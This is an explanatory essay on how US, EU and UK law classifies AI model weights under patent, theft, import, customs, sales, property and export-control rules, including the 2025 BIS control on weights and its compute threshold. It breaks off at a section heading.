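# How the law classifies AI model weights: goods, code, data or expression

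## What model weights are and how law sorts things

Model weights are the numbers that training produces in an AI model. Together with the model's architecture, the plan of how those numbers connect, they make up a working model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and sell access to the model over a network, while developers of open-weight models post the weights for anyone to download. Businesses increasingly use both. The law firm Cooley tells companies in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that open-weight models raise different legal questions from hosted AI services or ordinary open-source software.

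Most of the laws that apply to model weights are older than the technology, so judges and officials in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have to fit weights into categories written for merchandise, computer programs, published writing or confidential papers. The fit can be awkward. For example, a 2026 government order on Anthropic's models raised the question of whether using a model remotely is an export.

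### What the file holds and how a computer uses it

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units called neurons. NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026), a commentary on a British patent case, sets out the arithmetic. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and multiplies each by a weight. It adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed formula, the activation function. The result goes on to the next layer. For a neuron with inputs x, weights w, bias b and activation function f:

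output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 4, the total is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. A common activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 2. If the second weight is −2 instead, the total is 1 − 6 + 4 = −1 and the output is 0. The formula is the same in both cases, but changing one stored number changed the output.

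A weight file is a very long list of such numbers, with markers for where each belongs. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe an entry in lay terms: matrix number 5 in layer 3 should contain 0.1, 1.2 and so on. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. Developers often round the numbers more coarsely to save space, and at four bits (half a byte) each, the same weights need about 0.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

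Nobody types these numbers in. Training usually starts from random values. The training program runs examples through the network and uses a "loss function" to measure how far each output falls from the target, which for a language model is typically the next fragment of a real text. A method called backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

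new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

After many rounds of training, the developers freeze the weights. They influence the result by choosing the data and the method. For instance, they can train a model towards a political viewpoint by feeding it texts that express it. But as Henderson and Lemley point out, developers do not control the individual numbers, which comes up in several of the legal arguments.

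To answer a prompt, a computer needs the weights and a program, called the inference code, that performs the multiplications in the order the architecture specifies. The code turns the prompt into numbers, passes them through the layers and gets a score for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference code is fairly simple, and many interchangeable programs can load the same weights. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain that a company running a commercial service adds a system prompt, a standing text instruction placed before the user's words, and filters on what enters and leaves the model. Someone who downloads only the weights gets neither the system prompt nor the filters.

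### Why the file is hard to place

Copying a weight file, like copying a song or a PDF, leaves the owner with the original, and the owner may never notice. But the copy may be useless to the person who has it, because running the file takes computing power, and the largest models need specialised chips that few can afford. Nobel and colleagues observe that when an open-weight model runs only on a handful of companies' chip clusters, those companies can still, in practice, restrict its use.

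People can't tell what a model can do by reading its weights. The file contains billions of decimal numbers, none of them labeled with an ability such as writing malware. Researchers can trace what some parts of a network respond to, but developers still learn what a model can do mainly by testing it.

The test results hold only for the weights that the developers tested. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which changes its weights and so its behaviour. It takes far less data and computing power than building a model from scratch. A healthcare company might fine-tune an open-weight model on medical records to get a diagnostic tool. Nobel and colleagues report that criminals fine-tuned the open model GPT-J into WormGPT, which writes malware and convincing phishing emails. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley saw no reliable way to stop harmful modification once the weights are released.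 In earlier work on techniques to make tampering harder, Henderson had conceded that an attacker with full access and unlimited resources will always defeat them.

A closed-weight model raises a different difficulty, because people all over the world can use it while the file stays on servers in one country. Users send prompts and receive answers through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A law that applies only when the file moves does not cover this kind of remote access.

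Developers can reproduce part of what a model can do without copying its weights. In distillation, they send the model a large number of prompts, collect its answers and train a new model on them. Because no weights are copied, comparing the two files would prove little. Henderson and Lemley say researchers have distilled any model they can access "with some ease". Many companies prohibit distillation in their terms of use, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, expressly permits it for its R1 model.

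Finally, nobody can recall model weights once they are public. When copies of Meta's Llama model appeared in unofficial repositories in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices. Henderson and Lemley recount that it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. A company can quickly correct a model it hosts, but it cannot correct copies that others have downloaded.

### What a label decides

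Lawyers might classify model weights as goods, software, technology, information, expression or secrets. These words overlap in ordinary speech, but in law each belongs to particular statutes, and the choice of label determines which act triggers the rule, who is responsible for that act, and what the remedy is.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company copies the weights of its closed model and posts them on a foreign website, where a stranger downloads them, fine-tunes the model and uses it to defraud a pensioner. If the weights are a trade secret, the law applies to the engineer's act of taking or disclosing them, and the company can sue for damages and for a court order, though the order will probably come too late. If they are controlled technology, the law applies to the transfer abroad, and the government can penalise whoever made it. If they are a product, the pensioner can try to claim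 compensation from the company, which will reply that it never put the weights on the market. If posting them is expression, a government that orders the website to remove them may have to justify the order under the constitutional protection of speech. If they are goods, the company will first have to show that it is missing something, which is difficult because it still has its own copy.

Several of these can be true of the same file at once, since each statute has its own definitions and its own purpose.

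### Software or data

The most developed argument about labels is over whether weights are software. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI Models Weights Protected Databases* (2024) treats the inference code as a classic piece of software that presents no particular difficulties. The much larger file of weights is harder to classify.

British judges have examined at length whether a trained neural network is a computer program, in a patent case. Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on a neural network that recommends music, video or text likely to produce a similar emotional response to a file the user already likes. UK law, following the European Patent Convention, excludes "programs for computers … as such" from patents, so the company had good reason to argue that its network was not a program. The patent office argued that it was. The company won in the High Court in 2023. According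 to CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top*, the judge distinguished the program that trains a network from the trained network, which in his view applies its own weights without relying on instructions.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2024. Lord Justice Birss's reasoning, reproduced in Wolters Kluwer's *An Emotional Roller-Coaster*, is still the best statement of the case for classifying weights as software. He reasoned that the same machine will process information differently if it is loaded with different weights, so the weights are "a set of instructions for a computer to do something". This is true even though they lack the "if this, then that" form of conventional code and work largely in parallel. It is also true even though no programmer wrote them, because programmers don't write the final form of ordinary software either. A compiler generates that machine code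 from the code they write.

In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court, in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), unanimously agreed that a neural network is a program, but for different reasons. It treated the network as an abstract model, separate from any machine that runs it, and defined a program as a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. According to the headnotes in IPPT's *Artificial Neural Networks are "programs for computers"* (2026), there is no legal reason to distinguish instructions created by a computer from those created by a human, and the network is still a program if a manufacturer builds its frozen weights into a circuit.

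The ruling's reach is less clear than the headlines suggested, because it interprets only one exclusion in patent law. It also concerns the whole network, including its architecture and activation functions, and a bare weight file holds only part of that. Birss's wording covers the bare file more directly. The label also did little to help the patent office, because the Supreme Court held that a claim involving any hardware escapes the exclusion. The office then had to examine the application on other grounds, and Digital Policy Alert records that it refused the patent on 1 October 2026 for lack of an inventive step.

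Hannah Yee-Fen Lim of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) made the opposing case before the Supreme Court ruled. NTU's *When Courts Misunderstand AI in the Age of Neural Networks* (2025) summarises her argument that computing depends on a distinction between instructions, which tell a machine what to do, and data, which the instructions act upon. On her account, weights are values that result from a computation, not instructions. In some hardware networks they take the form of resistors, and Lim thinks a resistor is plainly not a line of code. The Supreme Court's answer to the resistor example is that the same instructions can take more than one physical form. That seems right, but it assumes that the weights are instructions.

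Henderson and Lemley have a better reply to the comparison with compilers, which is that machine code translates something a person wrote, and so carries that person's choices, while weights don't translate anything a person wrote. This difference matters a good deal in copyright law, which requires a human author, but the Supreme Court found it irrelevant to patents.

Volunteers who assemble free versions of the Linux operating system have also had to classify weights to know what they may distribute. A 2024 message to the Fedora project's legal mailing list, *AI/ML Model and Pre-Trained Weight Packaging in Fedora*, proposed treating weights as "content", like images and audio, because "Weights don't function by themselves." The same contributor thought the project might reasonably compare them to machine code instead. In *Back to basics*, jzb (2025), an editor at the Linux news site LWN,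 objected to the audio comparison because people use a model to get a task done, and a transcription program gives vastly different results depending on which model it loads. A reader's comment under LWN's *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025) argued that weights also differ from compiled programs, since people can study and modify weights and build new models from them. Debian, another Linux project, considered a resolution to deny its free-software status to models that come without their training data or training program, but the proposer withdrew it (*Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, 2025).

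Lim and Birss both describe the arithmetic correctly but differ over what to call the machine. If the machine is the chip, the inference code supplies the commands (multiply, add, apply the function) and the weights are numbers the chip reads, as Lim says. If the machine is the chip with the inference code already loaded, the weights determine how it behaves, and Birss is right to say that they program it. Both descriptions fit the engineering, so the choice between them must depend on the purpose of the particular law.

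A patent judge and a copyright judge could agree entirely on what weights do and still disagree on whether to treat them like a program. Henderson and Lemley call the weights the "procedure" that makes up an AI's functionality, which sounds like a description of software. But they use this point to argue that American copyright probably does not protect weights, because the statute excludes procedures.

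### Four ways a category can fail

A legal category can be too narrow, so that weights fall outside a rule whose purpose plainly covers them, or too broad, so that it includes things it shouldn't. The Supreme Court faced both problems in defining a computer. The company's definition, a device with a central processor that executes a sequence of logical instructions, would have excluded analogue and quantum computers. The Court of Appeal's definition, a machine which processes information, would have included a basic oven, a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox. Definitions of an AI model carry the same two risks, and a drafter who fixes one problem can easily create the other.

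A legal category may describe weights well and still regulate the wrong act. A rule that applies only when someone transfers the file does not cover remote access, and a safety check at publication comes before the fine-tuning that may make the model dangerous.

The rule may also *burden the wrong person*. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given developers monitoring and other duties that continued after a model's release. Nobel and colleagues argue that no developer of a frontier open-weight model could have met these duties, because the developer cannot patch released copies, enforce safeguards on them or prevent their misuse. Whoever runs a particular copy has much more control over it.

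## Theft, customs and sales law: rules that need goods or articles

Many laws on theft, imports and sales apply only to "goods" or "articles", words that legislators chose with physical things in mind. Courts have ruled several times on whether computer code qualifies. The leading cases concern bootleg records, trading software and dental aligners, so applying them to model weights requires some inference.

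### Stolen goods

The National Stolen Property Act makes it a federal crime to move "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth $5,000 or more across a state or national border, knowing they were stolen. Congress passed it in 1934 to extend a law against car thieves, who used to escape local police by driving into the next state.

Prosecutors later tried to apply the Act to intellectual property. Paul Dowling, a collector of Elvis Presley recordings, had unreleased performances pressed onto records, and he and his partners shipped thousands of albums from Los Angeles to Baltimore and Miami without paying the owners of the songs. The government argued that the albums were stolen because they contained music Dowling had no right to distribute. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). The albums were goods, but nobody had stolen them. The Court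 read the Act as requiring "some prior physical taking" of the same item that is later shipped. It added that a copyright infringer does not take physical control of the copyright or wholly deprive the owner of its use. A developer whose weights have been copied is in much the same position as those copyright owners, since it can keep running its model.

The case closest to a theft of weights involved Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer on Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system, who accepted a job at a start-up that wanted to build a rival system. On his last day at the bank, in June 2009, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code (human-readable program instructions) and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He then downloaded the code at home in New Jersey and took parts of it to Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months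 in prison.

In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed the conviction. It held that Aleynikov had taken "purely intangible property embodied in a purely intangible format". The Act covers a thing only if it was already a good when it was stolen, so storing the code on a laptop and flash drive afterwards made no difference. Prosecutors pointed out that Congress had added "transmits" and "transfers" to the Act in 1988, but the judges replied that this was meant for electronic transfers of money, which the Act lists separately from goods.

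One precedent they relied on was a 1998 case in which another appeals court considered the theft of numerical codes that truckers used to collect money at truck stops. The court held that the codes were information rather than goods because they were "simply sequences of digits", a phrase that also describes weights rather well.

The result changes if the thief takes the code on paper. Samarth Agrawal printed thousands of pages of trading code at the bank Société Générale and took them home. In *United States v. Agrawal* (2013), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction and said the paper "makes all the difference", though it conceded that there may be little moral difference between the two men.

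A trillion weights printed at a thousand to a page would fill a billion pages, so someone stealing a large model would realistically use a portable drive. The judges in Aleynikov's case expressly declined to decide whether taking a disc or thumb drive would count as stealing goods. Their reasoning suggests that the answer may depend on who owns the drive. Some tangible property has to come from the victim, and the judges in Agrawal's case stressed that the paper belonged to the bank. An employee who walks out with the company's drive has probably stolen goods, while one who copies the weights onto a drive from home has arguably taken nothing physical from the company.

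Two other requirements should be easier to meet. The stolen item must be valuable enough, and even a cheap drive may qualify because the Supreme Court accepted in *Dowling* that an item can owe most of its value to what is recorded on it. The item must also be something people ordinarily trade, and the Second Circuit counts trade on a black market.

### How the same upload became a crime in New York

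A few months after Aleynikov won his federal appeal, New York prosecutors charged him under a 1967 state law. It applies to anyone who makes "a tangible reproduction or representation" of "secret scientific material", including by electronic means, with intent to appropriate the use of that material. A jury convicted him again. The trial judge threw out the verdict because Aleynikov had never put the code on paper, but an appeals court restored it. In *People v. Aleynikov* (2018), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, unanimously upheld the conviction.

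Aleynikov's lawyers argued that "tangible" means touchable and that nobody can touch code. The court answered that nobody can really touch ink on a page either, and adopted another dictionary meaning, "having physical form". Witnesses had testified that a stored file takes up physical space on a disk, and a German officer had described the two 400-gigabyte hard drives removed from the server. The court reasoned that the copy on that server was physical, even though the code might be intangible in the abstract.

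The federal judges had looked at the signal that left Goldman, while the New York judges looked at the disk in Germany that the signal changed. Both descriptions are accurate, and each follows from the wording of the statute that the court applied.

New York's law can also apply when the owner still has the original. Aleynikov said he never meant to deprive Goldman of its code, but the law requires only an intent to "appropriate", and the court held that planning to keep control of a copy permanently was enough. In 1967, the legislature was responding to a federal prosecution of people who borrowed a drug company's secret documents, photocopied them and put them back. It wanted the law to reach a thief who photographs a blueprint and leaves the original in place.

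This wording suits weights much better than "goods" does, since anyone who copies a weight file must store it on some disk. It is less clear whether weights are secret scientific material. The definition, quoted in *Another Decision In Goldman Code Theft Case* (Waisnor, 2018), covers any record or article that represents or records all or part of "a scientific or technical process, invention or formula". The material must also be inaccessible to unauthorised people and give an advantage over competitors. Aleynikov did not dispute that source code qualified, so the court did not have to examine the point. Closed weights probably qualify too, because they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Open weights cannot, since anyone can get them. A rival who distils a closed model would probably not commit this offence either, because the new weights do not reproduce the old ones.

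A developer could also bring a civil claim in New York for conversion, the wrong of taking control of someone else's property. The state's highest court allowed such a claim over computer files in 2007, after an insurer repossessed an agent's leased computer system and cut off the agent's access to the customer records on it. But the ruling concerned records "indistinguishable from printed documents", and the agent had lost the use of them. The ruling would help more against an attacker who blocks the developer's access to its weights than against one who copies them.

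Congress responded to the federal case by broadening the trade secret law. Prosecutors had also charged Aleynikov with stealing a trade secret, under a provision that covered only secrets connected with a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. The Second Circuit reversed that conviction too, because Goldman never meant to sell or license its trading system. Judge Calabresi agreed reluctantly and hoped that Congress would return to the issue. Within the year, the *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012* replaced the limiting words with "a product or service used in or intended for use in" commerce. Orrick's *President Obama Signs into Law the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act* (2013) quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, as saying that the new language would cover internal code like Goldman's.

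The word "service" matters for developers of closed-weight models because they sell access. But Congress did not change the phrase "goods, wares, merchandise" in the stolen property statute. A federal prosecutor charging someone with uploading a company's weights would therefore have to rely on trade secret law, which depends on secrecy rather than physical form.

### Infringing imports

A US company that faces unfair competition from abroad can complain to the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that can stop infringing products at the border. Its power comes from section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which covers the importation of "articles".

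ClearCorrect made plastic aligners that straighten teeth in stages. Its American company scanned models of a patient's teeth and sent the scans to an affiliate in Pakistan. Staff there designed the tooth positions for each stage and sent back digital models. The American company then 3D-printed these models and moulded the aligners over the prints. A competitor, Align Technology, complained that this infringed its patents. Only data had entered the United States, but the ITC decided that the data was an article.

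The Federal Circuit, in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015), overturned that decision, with one judge dissenting. The 1930 Act took the word "article" from a 1922 tariff law, so the court consulted dictionaries of the period and concluded that an article is a "material thing". It acknowledged that a transmission has physical properties, such as the mass of its electrons, but thought that common sense distinguishes it from a material thing. Other courts need not read the word this way in other statutes, and a British court has held that an "article" in UK copyright law can be intangible.

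Suppose the ITC finds that a foreign developer's weights infringe an American company's patent. If the developer mails the weights to a customer in Texas on a portable drive, the ITC can probably order customs officers to keep the drive out, because it is a material thing. This is uncertain because the Federal Circuit distinguished data on a disk or thumb drive from data sent electronically but did not rule on data stored that way. If the customer instead downloads the same file from a server in Singapore, no article has entered the country and the ITC has no jurisdiction. The American company can still sue for patent infringement in an ordinary court, but it loses the remedy at the border. The same is true if the weights stay in Singapore and the customer uses the model by remote access.

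### Customs duties on downloads

Trade negotiators use the term "electronic transmissions", which directly covers downloads. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) recounts that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had regularly renewed a promise since 1998 not to charge customs duties on these transmissions. This moratorium applied to software, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), so it presumably also applied to downloaded weights.

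The moratorium expired on 30 March 2026, when ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to agree on an extension. The US trade representative's office blamed Brazil and Turkey, which it said had blocked a proposal to extend it to the end of 2030 (USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026)). The moratorium had also lapsed after a failed meeting in Seattle in 1999, and members restored it two years later, the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told journalists (Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals*). Members have not restored it this time, and a two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council in October 2026 produced no decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

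Some members are going ahead with a separate agreement on electronic commerce. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* says it includes a ban on such duties. The agreement's standing within the WTO is disputed. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that at the October meeting the United States criticised Okonjo-Iweala for accepting the deposit of the agreement, and the European Union defended her right to do so.

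The lapse does not by itself put a tariff on weights. A government that wanted one would have to enact it, detect the downloads and decide what they were worth. Customs duties are usually a percentage of an item's value, so a duty on an open-weight model that its developer gives away might raise nothing. When someone uses a model hosted abroad, the weights do not move, but the prompts and answers cross the border as electronic transmissions, and a government might try to tax those too.

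### Whether a download is a sale of goods

Nearly every American state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales. It covers "goods", meaning movable things, and gives buyers certain warranties, such as that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, unless the seller disclaims them. Courts have long applied it to packaged software. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court compared a program to music, which is not a good in itself but becomes one when sold on a compact disc. By that reasoning, weights sold on a drive are goods. Courts have been less consistent about downloads, and some apply Article 2 to them by analogy. A sale under the Code also requires ownership to pass for a price, so a free download of an open-weight model is not a sale, and many paid licences may not be either. A customer who pays for remote access to a model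 is buying a service.

The EU's highest court took a broader view of downloads, deciding that electronically supplied software can be a good. The case concerned a sales agent, The Software Incubator, which promoted software for Computer Associates until Computer Associates ended the arrangement. EU law protects agents who sell goods but not those who sell services, so the agent's rights depended on how the law classified the software. Customers had received it through an emailed link to a download portal, never on a disc. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU decides electronically supplied software can be a 'good'* explains that the English Court of Appeal had held in 2018 that software delivered this way was not a good.

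The CJEU reached the opposite conclusion in *The Software Incubator Ltd v Computer Associates (UK) Ltd* (2021), holding that supplying software electronically is a "sale of goods" under the directive on commercial agents if the customer pays a fee for a licence of unlimited duration. According to RPC's *The meaning of "sale of goods" under the Commercial Agents Directive* (2022), whether there is a sale is likely to depend on the scope of the customer's licence.

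If weights count as software, a company that pays once for a perpetual licence and downloads them has bought goods under this directive. A one-year licence for the same file might not be a sale, and a free download would lack the required fee. The judgment interprets only one directive, so it does not establish that weights are goods throughout EU law. Still, the ruling avoids making an agent's protection depend on whether the customer received a disc, a distinction that would be hard to justify.

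### Whether anyone can own the file itself

English law has traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. A "thing in possession" is a physical object, and a "thing in action" is a right that someone can enforce in court, such as a debt. Yang (2025), in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, describes the longstanding problem of fitting digital assets into these categories. A bitcoin, for example, is neither a physical object nor a claim against anyone.

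Parliament addressed the problem in December 2025 with the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which has a single operative provision. Under it, a thing "is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights merely because" it belongs to neither of the traditional categories. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026), says this creates a third category of property, but another firm, Hill Dickinson, says in *Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025* that the Act introduces no new category and leaves judges to apply the existing common law tests case by case. The wording supports Hill Dickinson, because it removes only one reason for refusing to treat something as property.

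A weight file has some of the characteristics that, according to Mishcon de Reya, English law looks for. It is definable and identifiable, since anyone can check whether two files contain the same numbers. It is also permanent enough, because a finished file stays the same until someone alters or deletes it.

Whether weights can be transferred is more doubtful. When the owner of a bitcoin sends it to someone else, the shared ledger stops the owner from spending it again. Sending a weight file only creates another copy, and the recipient has to trust the sender to delete the original. Exclusive control depends on how the developer handles the weights. A company has it as long as it keeps them on a locked server, but gives it up by posting them for download.

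The hardest characteristic to satisfy is rivalrousness, which means that one person's use of a thing prevents someone else from using it. Any number of people can run the same weights at once on their own machines. A leak destroys the developer's exclusive position and much of the file's commercial value, but that loss comes from the end of secrecy, as it would with a leaked recipe, and does not make the file rivalrous. English judges have not yet decided the point for weights under the Act. On the existing tests, a file that can be freely copied is unlikely to qualify, even if the company restricts access to it. The company would still own the drive that holds the weights, as a thing in possession, but a thief who copied the weights over a network would not have taken the drive.

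## Export controls: weights as controlled technology

The laws on theft and imports are hard to apply to weights because the file has no physical form of its own. Export law largely avoids this problem, since it has long covered blueprints and know-how as well as machines. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to civilian items that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. In January 2025, BIS added an entry for model weights to its list of controlled items. It never enforced the entry, which it deleted in November 2026.

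### Commodity, software or technology

Every item under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) is a commodity, software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines a commodity as "any article, material, or supply except technology and software". A portable drive is therefore a commodity, but the weights stored on it must be software or technology for the EAR to cover them separately.

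Software is a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in a form that a computer can execute or convert. Weights should easily meet the tangible-medium requirement, since every stored file is on some disk. Lord Justice Birss and Hannah Yee-Fen Lim disagreed, in the context of patents, about whether weights are instructions. Birss's reasoning would make weights software and Lim's would not, but neither binds an American official.

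A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2016) defines technology as "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation, installation, maintenance" or repair of an item. This works well for a jet engine, where the engine is the item and the technology is the drawings for building it and the manual for running it.

With a finished AI model, the separate item is hard to identify. If it is the model, the weights are most of it. Training produces them, and the information needed to produce them is the training code, the choice of data and the developer's techniques. Someone could argue instead that the item is the inference code and that the weights are information necessary for operating it. That reading fits the wording, but inference code is simple and often free, so the weights would be technology for an item that nobody wants to control.

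Many technology entries on the list are narrower still, covering only technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the part "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". This test applies only if there is a listed item with a specified performance level, so weights do not meet it merely by being responsible for a model's performance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights themselves on its control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology. Yet the rule that created the entry, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations". Classifying weights as technology could have affected companies with foreign staff, because releasing technology to a foreign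 person inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". But BIS waived the licence requirement for such releases to people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied places.

### The January 2025 control

The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration and dealt mostly with chips. Its entry for weights covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters meant "any value learned during training", so the entry covered biases as well as weights.

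A company needed a licence to send such a file from the United States to any other country, from one foreign country to another, or between parties within a foreign country. For most destinations, BIS would presume that it should refuse the licence. BIS reasoned that a terrorist group with a copy could gain permanent access to everything the model can do, and that the file would be difficult to contain after even one diversion because anyone can copy it with basic equipment.

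BIS relaxed the licence requirement for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. They could receive weights without a licence at home and in most other countries, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, sets out the security conditions that the storage site had to meet. The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used, in server rooms without windows. If data could flow out through an interface fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined API. For a 2-terabyte file, that speed is about 127 kilobytes a second.

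The table shows how this would have worked for an American developer with a closed-weight model above the threshold.

| What the developer does | Result under the 2025 rule |
| --- | --- |
| Sends the weights to a Canadian company's data centre in Canada or Brazil | No licence needed if the site meets the security conditions |
| Sends the weights to a Brazilian company in Brazil | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
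| Sends the weights to a Chinese company in China | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
| Lets the Brazilian company use the model through an API | No new restriction |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | No licence needed |

BIS deliberately left API access uncontrolled so that foreign customers could use the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure locations.

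### Counting to 10²⁶

The usual estimate of training computation multiplies three numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight that training takes for each token. The computer multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per weight. Backpropagation takes roughly another four, because the computer must work out how the error depends on each weight and on the signals passing between the layers.

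A model with 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶

This model is just over the threshold. If it had been trained on 33 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.9 × 10²⁵, and the developer could have sent the weights to Brazil without a licence under this entry, though the two models would probably have been almost equally capable.

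The size of the file doesn't show whether a model reaches the threshold either, because some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the estimate counts only the weights in use. Training a model that has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion per token on 34 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

BIS chose computation as a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It relied on research showing that, for a given architecture, more training computation goes with better results. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. BIS said that models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation of models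 to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

But the number of operations used to train a model does not measure what the model can do. It leaves out the quality of the data and improvements in method, and BIS acknowledged that private algorithmic advances let some developers get more capability from the same computation. A model trained mostly on virology can have the same count as one trained mostly on poetry. The count also omits the computation a model uses while answering, although some models do much better when they use more of it.

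The threshold could also miss models trained by distillation. The rule counted fine-tuning as training but did not count collecting and curating training data. If a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of a stronger model's answers, the training takes an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold. The computation behind the stronger model arguably doesn't count, because its answers are training data. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available. A threshold based on test results would have caught more of these cases, but it would have been harder to apply before training, and developers could have disputed the choice of tests.

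### Open models and weaker closed ones

The entry excluded any model whose weights had been "published", however much computation its training took. BIS also excluded closed-weight models weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert their weights if a better model was free to download.

To apply this second exclusion, officials would estimate how many operations it takes to train a model as capable as the best published one, judging capability by a combination of widely used benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations than this estimate needed no licence. A developer could classify its own model, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to decide.

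The exclusion made the threshold move. Suppose a new open-weight model performs as well as a closed one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Every closed model trained with fewer operations would then be exempt. The exclusion applied wherever the published model came from, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by publishing its own weights. BIS's reasoning is sound if the concern is what a thief would gain from one particular file. But it also means that the control on closed models would have narrowed as open-weight models became more capable.

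### Fine-tuned versions

BIS allowed some extra training so that people could adapt open-weight models without falling under the control. The limit was 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations that officials attributed to the best published model, whichever was higher.

Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The limit on additional private training is then 2.25 × 10²⁵. If a company downloads the model and adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is over the general threshold, but the new weights are still exempt. If it adds 3 × 10²⁵ instead, it exceeds the limit and needs a licence to export the result.

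Closed-weight models had no such allowance. A closed model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the threshold after another 6 × 10²⁴ operations of fine-tuning.

These limits are a poor measure of danger. The criminals who made WormGPT from an open model would have stayed well within them. The limits do make sense as a way to stop a developer from doing most of its training in private and then claiming the exemption because it started from a published file.

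### Models trained abroad

The control also covered weights that had never been in the United States. BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to things made abroad with American technology. It treated the data centre as a plant, the controlled chips as major components of that plant, and the weights as its output. This is one of the few places where the law has described weights as something a factory makes, even though the entry classified them as technology.

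If a Swedish company had trained an above-threshold model in Finland on chips subject to the EAR, it would have needed a US licence to sell a copy of the weights to a Brazilian company, even though neither company is American and the file never passed through the United States. It would still have needed the licence after training the model further on chips outside the EAR or quantising it (rounding the weights to shrink the file), because the regulatory text in AGORA extends the rule to versions changed by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques".

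BIS defended this reach by saying that training at this scale required advanced chips and related equipment, and that many foreign developers used items made with US technology. The argument depends on the dominance of US technology, since the rule would not have covered a developer who trained a model entirely on equipment outside the EAR.

BIS also warned cloud companies that if they rented computing power to a customer from outside the allied group to train a model above the threshold, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A company that ignored the warning risked having "aided and abetted" a violation.

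### Why published weights escape

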